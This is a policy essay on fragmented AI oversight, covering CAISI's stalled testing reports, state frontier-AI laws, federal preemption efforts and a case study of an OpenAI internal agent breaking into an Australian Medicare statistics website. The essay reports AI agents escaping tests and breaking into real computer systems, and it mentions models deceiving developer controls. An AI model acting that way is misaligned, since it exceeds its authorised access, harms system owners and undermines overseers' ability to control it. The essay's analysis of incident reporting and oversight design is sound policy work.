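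### Turf, money or doubts about regulation

Rivalry between agencies may have stalled public testing, but so may CAISI's small size. Gold puts its staff at about 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million, while the Associated Press puts the funding at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The June order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

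A small budget limits how many models CAISI can test, but it can't explain why publication stopped so suddenly. The centre published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 1 May with much the same resources. The centre's small size may have made it easier for officials to argue that the NSA should do the work.

Changes of leadership are also only part of the explanation. In April the administration asked Collin Burns to resign days after hiring him as director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months. Nobody gave a reason (Quartz, 2026). The director of NIST has since run the centre as well as his own agency. Fall was in charge both when the announcement disappeared and when the reports stopped, so a vacancy did not cause either. The vacancy since July has probably made it harder for the centre to regain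 its role.

The administration was also divided over whether to regulate AI at all, which is the most convincing explanation for the weakness of the review. It would account for the order's postponement, the cut in the reported review period from 90 days to 30, the ban on using the order for licensing, and the later turn to self-policing. A single agency under the same President would probably have had no power to block a release either.

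The White House silenced one testing body while it was giving testing duties to others. Rivalry over jurisdiction and a preference for secrecy among security officials both fit this better than reluctance to regulate does. The evidence for rivalry comes mostly from unnamed people, many of whom had a stake in the outcome. Still, officials on different sides described the same dispute over who should do the work, and the White House cited poor coordination when it moved CAISSI's staff.

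The rivalry did not clearly delay any developer. The most easily measured delay, OpenAI's 12 days, followed a government request, and there is no evidence that disagreement between agencies lengthened it. But the public lost independent information. CAISSI had still not resumed publishing by November, after a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into real computer systems.

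### Three states with their own laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

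New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report incidents. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They must also register with the state by that date. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's consent before releasing a model, so adding another state with a similar law adds paperwork but doesn't give another regulator the power to block a release.

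A developer whose model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers may therefore have to tell New York within three days and California within 15 days. Most of the work is in establishing the facts, which the developer can do once for both reports. California's law also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. If the federal government adopted such a rule, California could stop requiring a separate report without repealing its law.

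No federal rule yet requires AI companies to tell the government about security breaches or attempts to bypass safeguards. The Super Intelligence Force is considering whether the law should require this. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to submit its findings. Until Congress or an agency acts on those findings, a state may receive an early warning that the federal testers do not.

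In November New York also launched what its governor's office called the first state-run AI testing programme, at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. The state can publish its findings, but the scientists can study only what companies have made public, so they can't examine a model before its release. CAISSI has had access to models before release through its agreements but has stopped publishing what it finds.

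### The December 2025 order against state laws

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Bullock (2025), a lawyer, found it nearly identical in substance to a draft that had leaked the month before. In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding, and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

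An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power. Otherwise the administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order may discourage states that don't want a lawsuit, but it did not stop New York from setting up its testing programme or preparing to enforce the RAISE Act.

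In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law that built on the December order. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) that the recommendations did too little to protect people from harm.

A national law could spare developers from following different rules in different states, which is a reasonable aim because most models are sold nationwide. But the result depends on what replaces the state rules. If Congress replaced the duty to report incidents to the states with a federal duty, developers would file one report instead of several. If it cancelled the state duties without replacing them, the overlap would become a legal gap, and a developer might not have to report a dangerous escape to anyone.

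### How Congress could assign the authority

Congress could settle who tests models more firmly than an executive order, which a later order can replace. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has worked on an AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy that Congress had authorised.

Some proposals would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. A duty to test would cover developers who decline to volunteer. It would not end the rivalry between CAISSI and the NSA unless the law also specified which of them receives the results and who must respond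 to bad results.

The Center for American Progress proposes letting the President temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its reasons, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. Unlike the June order, this would clearly empower one official to act in an emergency, and it would also make it harder to use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Much would depend on how quickly a court could hear the case. A developer might lose months of sales to a mistaken restriction, or the public might be exposed to a dangerous model if a judge suspended a justified one.

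The most centralised proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw superintelligent systems. It would also end the current default, under which developers can release a model if no agency objects.

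A new department would still need help from the NSA, which has the secret intelligence and much of the hacking expertise. The department could also inherit CAISI's staff shortage unless Congress paid for more people. Any of these bills not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

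## How far the findings carry over to advanced AI

The findings on neglect apply to advanced AI better than those on delay, because the EU, Britain and the United States all let developers release a model without anyone's consent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for three months. Poor coordination between authorities explains only a small part of that delay. Australia now plans to have a single AI safety regulator, an arrangement that suits some tasks better than others.

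### How advanced AI differs

The studies of dam licences and environmental reviews concern companies that must wait for officials, so it is unsafe to apply them where a company may release an AI system unless officials object. They would become relevant if a legislature required official consent before release. For now, the delay that matters is how long authorities take to act on a danger, and the cases of Flint and the driverless taxis are better guides to that.

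AI also changes faster than dams or water pipes, so the findings on the harm done by slow procedures apply to it more strongly. A year of reviews may be bearable for a dam that will run for decades, but a newer AI model may replace the one under review before the year is over. Attackers have become faster too. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

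The same speed weakens a common argument for having many authorities, which is that they learn from each other's results. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, where authorities built trust and common procedures over decades. Mengesha argues that AI may not allow time for this. Yet a rule made before the evidence is in may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one leaves people exposed (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

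Very few companies develop the most advanced models. Six signed the White House accord, whereas Michigan alone has more than 11,000 water systems. Officials can get to know every developer and agree in advance which agency deals with each one, so confusion should cause less neglect. The estimates of what fragmentation costs an average listed company can't safely be applied to these developers, which can easily afford to hire someone to read another agency's rules. The estimates may still fit the smaller companies that build products on the models. The finding on shared blind spots applies more strongly to advanced AI, because every regulator depends on the same few companies for its evidence.

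The finding that weak regulators let standards slip applies more strongly to advanced AI because expert staff are scarce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, and its American counterpart had about 30. If a thorough test of a model took twelve specialists, one authority with 36 could run three tests at once, but four authorities with nine each could not run any.

Regulators and developers also hire from the same small pool. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify*, which is about carrying out California's AI law, have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also make a regulator more likely to overlook the same things as the company it oversees.

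The Brazilian counties neglected pollution that flowed out of them, and a developer's home government may likewise neglect harm abroad. This finding applies less to a model that people everywhere use, which also endangers the government's own residents, than to a single break-in on another continent. The risk of neglect also grows when a harm crosses sectors. In Mengesha's example, a cyberattack compromises biological safety procedures in research laboratories, and a cybersecurity agency and a health regulator could each expect the other to take charge.

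The earlier argument for waiting when a mistake would be permanent is much stronger for open models, because nobody can recall the copies. But withdrawing a closed model does not undo the harm it has already done or remove stolen copies.

### Whom OpenAI had to tell about the Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Because OpenAI had not released the model, a rule requiring approval before public release would not have prevented the breach.

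Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute don't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

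Australian officials therefore account for nine of the 92 days. Even that is too long when attackers are as fast as Burke described. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Staff saw the message after almost 36 hours, a weekend passed, and on 15 September they confirmed the flaw and alerted the national cybersecurity centre. The news reached the prime minister's office four days later.

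OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If so, having more Australian regulators would not have provided a backup, because they would all have depended on OpenAI for information, as California's regulators had depended on Cruise.

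Australian law apparently did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Reporting deadlines elsewhere might not have helped. California's 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents would have expired on 27 August. According to the law firm Freshfields, these incidents include a loss of control that causes injury, or a model that deceives its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold. The Medicare breach caused no known injury, so California would probably have decided the same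 about it. The law does require large developers to manage the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, according to the evaluation group METR, so they must manage some risks without having to report every resulting incident.

New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but it does not apply until January 2027. European deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. Even a prompt report under one of these laws would have gone to officials in America or Europe, who would have had to think to tell Australia.

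In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to wait for all the facts before reporting.

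A reporting deadline would mainly shorten the second stage, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, and it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. To shorten the first stage, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself asked the state for such a requirement. It did so in August, the month it documented the Medicare breach.

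### Which problem to expect in which task

For decisions about releasing AI models, what happens when no agency acts is likely to matter more than how many agencies have authority. As long as developers can release a model unless an agency objects, the likely failure is that a dangerous model goes on sale without a proper check. If a legislature required every agency's consent, delay would become the main problem.

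The main risk after an incident is neglect, often because the authority that could act does not know about the incident. A company can easily send the same report to several authorities, so redundancy should work much as Landau hoped. An investigation, however, needs a named lead. The reports must also reach people who can use them. California's reports go to an emergency office and New York's to an office in its financial regulator, while an emergency management agency runs the Illinois law, according to the consultancy KPMG.

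These offices may struggle to compare the incident reports they receive. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, note that most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report AI incidents and no standard way to classify them. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying incidents, so they do not have to argue about definitions during an emergency.

Setting standards is the task that joint approval is most likely to delay, because a common standard is useful only if the authorities agree on it. The EU's late standards are an example. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that rules for frontier AI largely use the same methods, such as risk assessment and published safety plans, but differ in what they govern. Authorities may therefore find it easier to agree on how to run a test than on which models to require it for. If a single standard leaves out a danger,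 the regulators relying on it could all miss it, so each should be free to add its own tests.

When companies use AI within a single sector, the quality of that sector's regulator will usually matter most. A well-staffed financial regulator can check a bank's lending program without anyone's permission, while a weak one may miss problems that no other authority is looking for. For products that span sectors, such as a program that advises patients on both treatment and insurance, the greater danger is that regulators will neglect them.

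### The four authorities and the new model

The invented AI developer is ready to release its model, and the cybersecurity agency, the product-safety regulator, the data-protection authority and the state all have an interest in it. Suppose one in ten such models has a serious flaw that does $20 million of damage a month until someone stops it, or $200 million if no one does in the ten months before a newer model replaces this one. As in the earlier examples, each month of waiting costs $2 million, a review takes three months on average, and each authority independently notices a flaw 80 per cent of the time.

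Under joint approval, the four authorities review the model at the same time and the developer waits for the slowest. Under parallel powers, the developer releases the model immediately and any authority may stop it. Suppose the burden of acting is a quarter of what the result is worth to an authority, and an authority that acts stops the model after three months.

The third option is to make the cybersecurity agency the lead authority and give it three months to object. If it doesn't object by then, the developer may release the system. The other three agencies can read its file, and they catch half of the flaws it misses.

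| Arrangement | Wait before release | Serious flaws that nobody acts on | Average cost, closed model | Average cost, open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | 6.25 months | 0.2% | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Parallel powers | None | 16% | $8.2 million | $20 million |
| Lead authority | 3 months | 10% | $8 million | $8 million |

For a closed model, parallel powers and a lead authority do about equally well, while the drawbacks of joint approval outweigh its benefits. Joint approval would do better than parallel powers only if more than about 15 per cent of models had such a flaw. For an open model, parallel powers do worst, because people keep their copies and an order to stop comes too late.

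Taking the state out of joint approval would save only about three weeks, because the other three authorities would still be reviewing. If half of each authority's misses came from a blind spot they all shared, joint approval would let through 10 per cent of serious flaws instead of 0.2 per cent, and its average cost would rise to $14.5 million.

The lead authority's good result depends on having enough experts to finish its reviews in time. If it could finish only half of them in time, and the other authorities had no file to read for the rest, its average cost would rise from $8 million to $17 million. A short deadline without enough experts is therefore worse than slow joint approval.

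Parallel powers, by contrast, work much better if acting is easy. Suppose any authority can order a temporary halt within a month, at a cost of one hundredth of what the result is worth to it. Some authority then responds to almost every flaw, and the average cost for a closed model falls to about $2 million. If each authority also wrongly halted 5 per cent of safe models for a month, that would add only about $0.3 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest combining an easy power to halt closed models with a well-staffed lead authority that reviews open ones before release.

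### One AI authority or several

Researchers were discussing this choice well before the current models appeared. In 2020 Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether international AI governance should be centralised. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies were unsure which of many principles and standards to follow. Maas returned to the subject in a 2025 book, which Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect?* Maas sees possibilities in many overlapping institutions and does not look for a single blueprint. One attraction of such polycentric governance is that institutions can experiment and learn from one another.

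Australia's government changed its approach to AI oversight within a year. Its national plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators and an AI Safety Institute that could only advise, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In July 2026 an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). By November the government wanted a dedicated regulator. This partly fits Buzbee's prediction of strict reform after a crisis, although the prime minister had already promised national AI standards in July, before the government knew of the breach.

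The main argument for a single authority is that it could make the best use of scarce experts by assigning them to the most urgent model. Companies would also know where to report, and voters would know whom to blame. Under a single authority, OpenAI's email would presumably have gone to people who were expecting such messages.

Defenders of several authorities can reply that a merger does not create more experts. After Australia's announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the experts were in the plan. A single authority is also a single point of failure. The White House stopped CAISI's public reports with one instruction, but could not prevent New York from setting up its own testing programme.

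Other arguments for having several authorities are that sector regulators know their own industries and that states can try different rules. California's law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, but New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois required outside safety auditors. If the auditors prove useful, other states can adopt the same requirement.

Supporters of a central authority can answer that such experiments take years, and AI may advance too quickly for regulators to wait. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked developers to negotiate a safety pact because they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A central authority could also leave the sector regulators in place, test the underlying model once, and share the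 results with every regulator whose sector uses it.

There is a stronger case for a single authority to test models and receive incident reports, since both tasks need speed and rare skills. Oversight of how hospitals, banks and employers use AI has a stronger case for being divided among several authorities. Under either arrangement, an independent body should be able to publish its own findings, in case the central authority makes a mistake or comes under political pressure.

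Neither side's design works across borders alone. Australia's new regulator will need the cooperation of American companies, and perhaps of American officials. Chesterman reports that governments had little interest in, or money for, an ambitious global institution when they discussed AI at the United Nations in 2024. He also objects that arguments about what "we" should build overlook who has power. A few companies decide what to develop and when to release it, while states control markets and infrastructure but may have little incentive to use that control for a common purpose. The best answer to this objection is that some states do use that control, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

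Mengesha proposes a compromise that leaves each authority's powers unchanged. A public body would write scenarios, such as an AI agent breaking into a government system. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would then file plans that state what would make them act and what they would do. The public body would compare the plans and point out gaps and duplication. If OpenAI and Services Australia had filed plans for such a break-in, someone might have noticed that OpenAI's warning would go to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

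Companies have reasons to resist making precise plans. Vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators, and a precise one may commit them to a costly pause while their competitors carry on. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. But the proposal is untested, and the public body would need some of the same scarce experts to judge whether the plans were any good.
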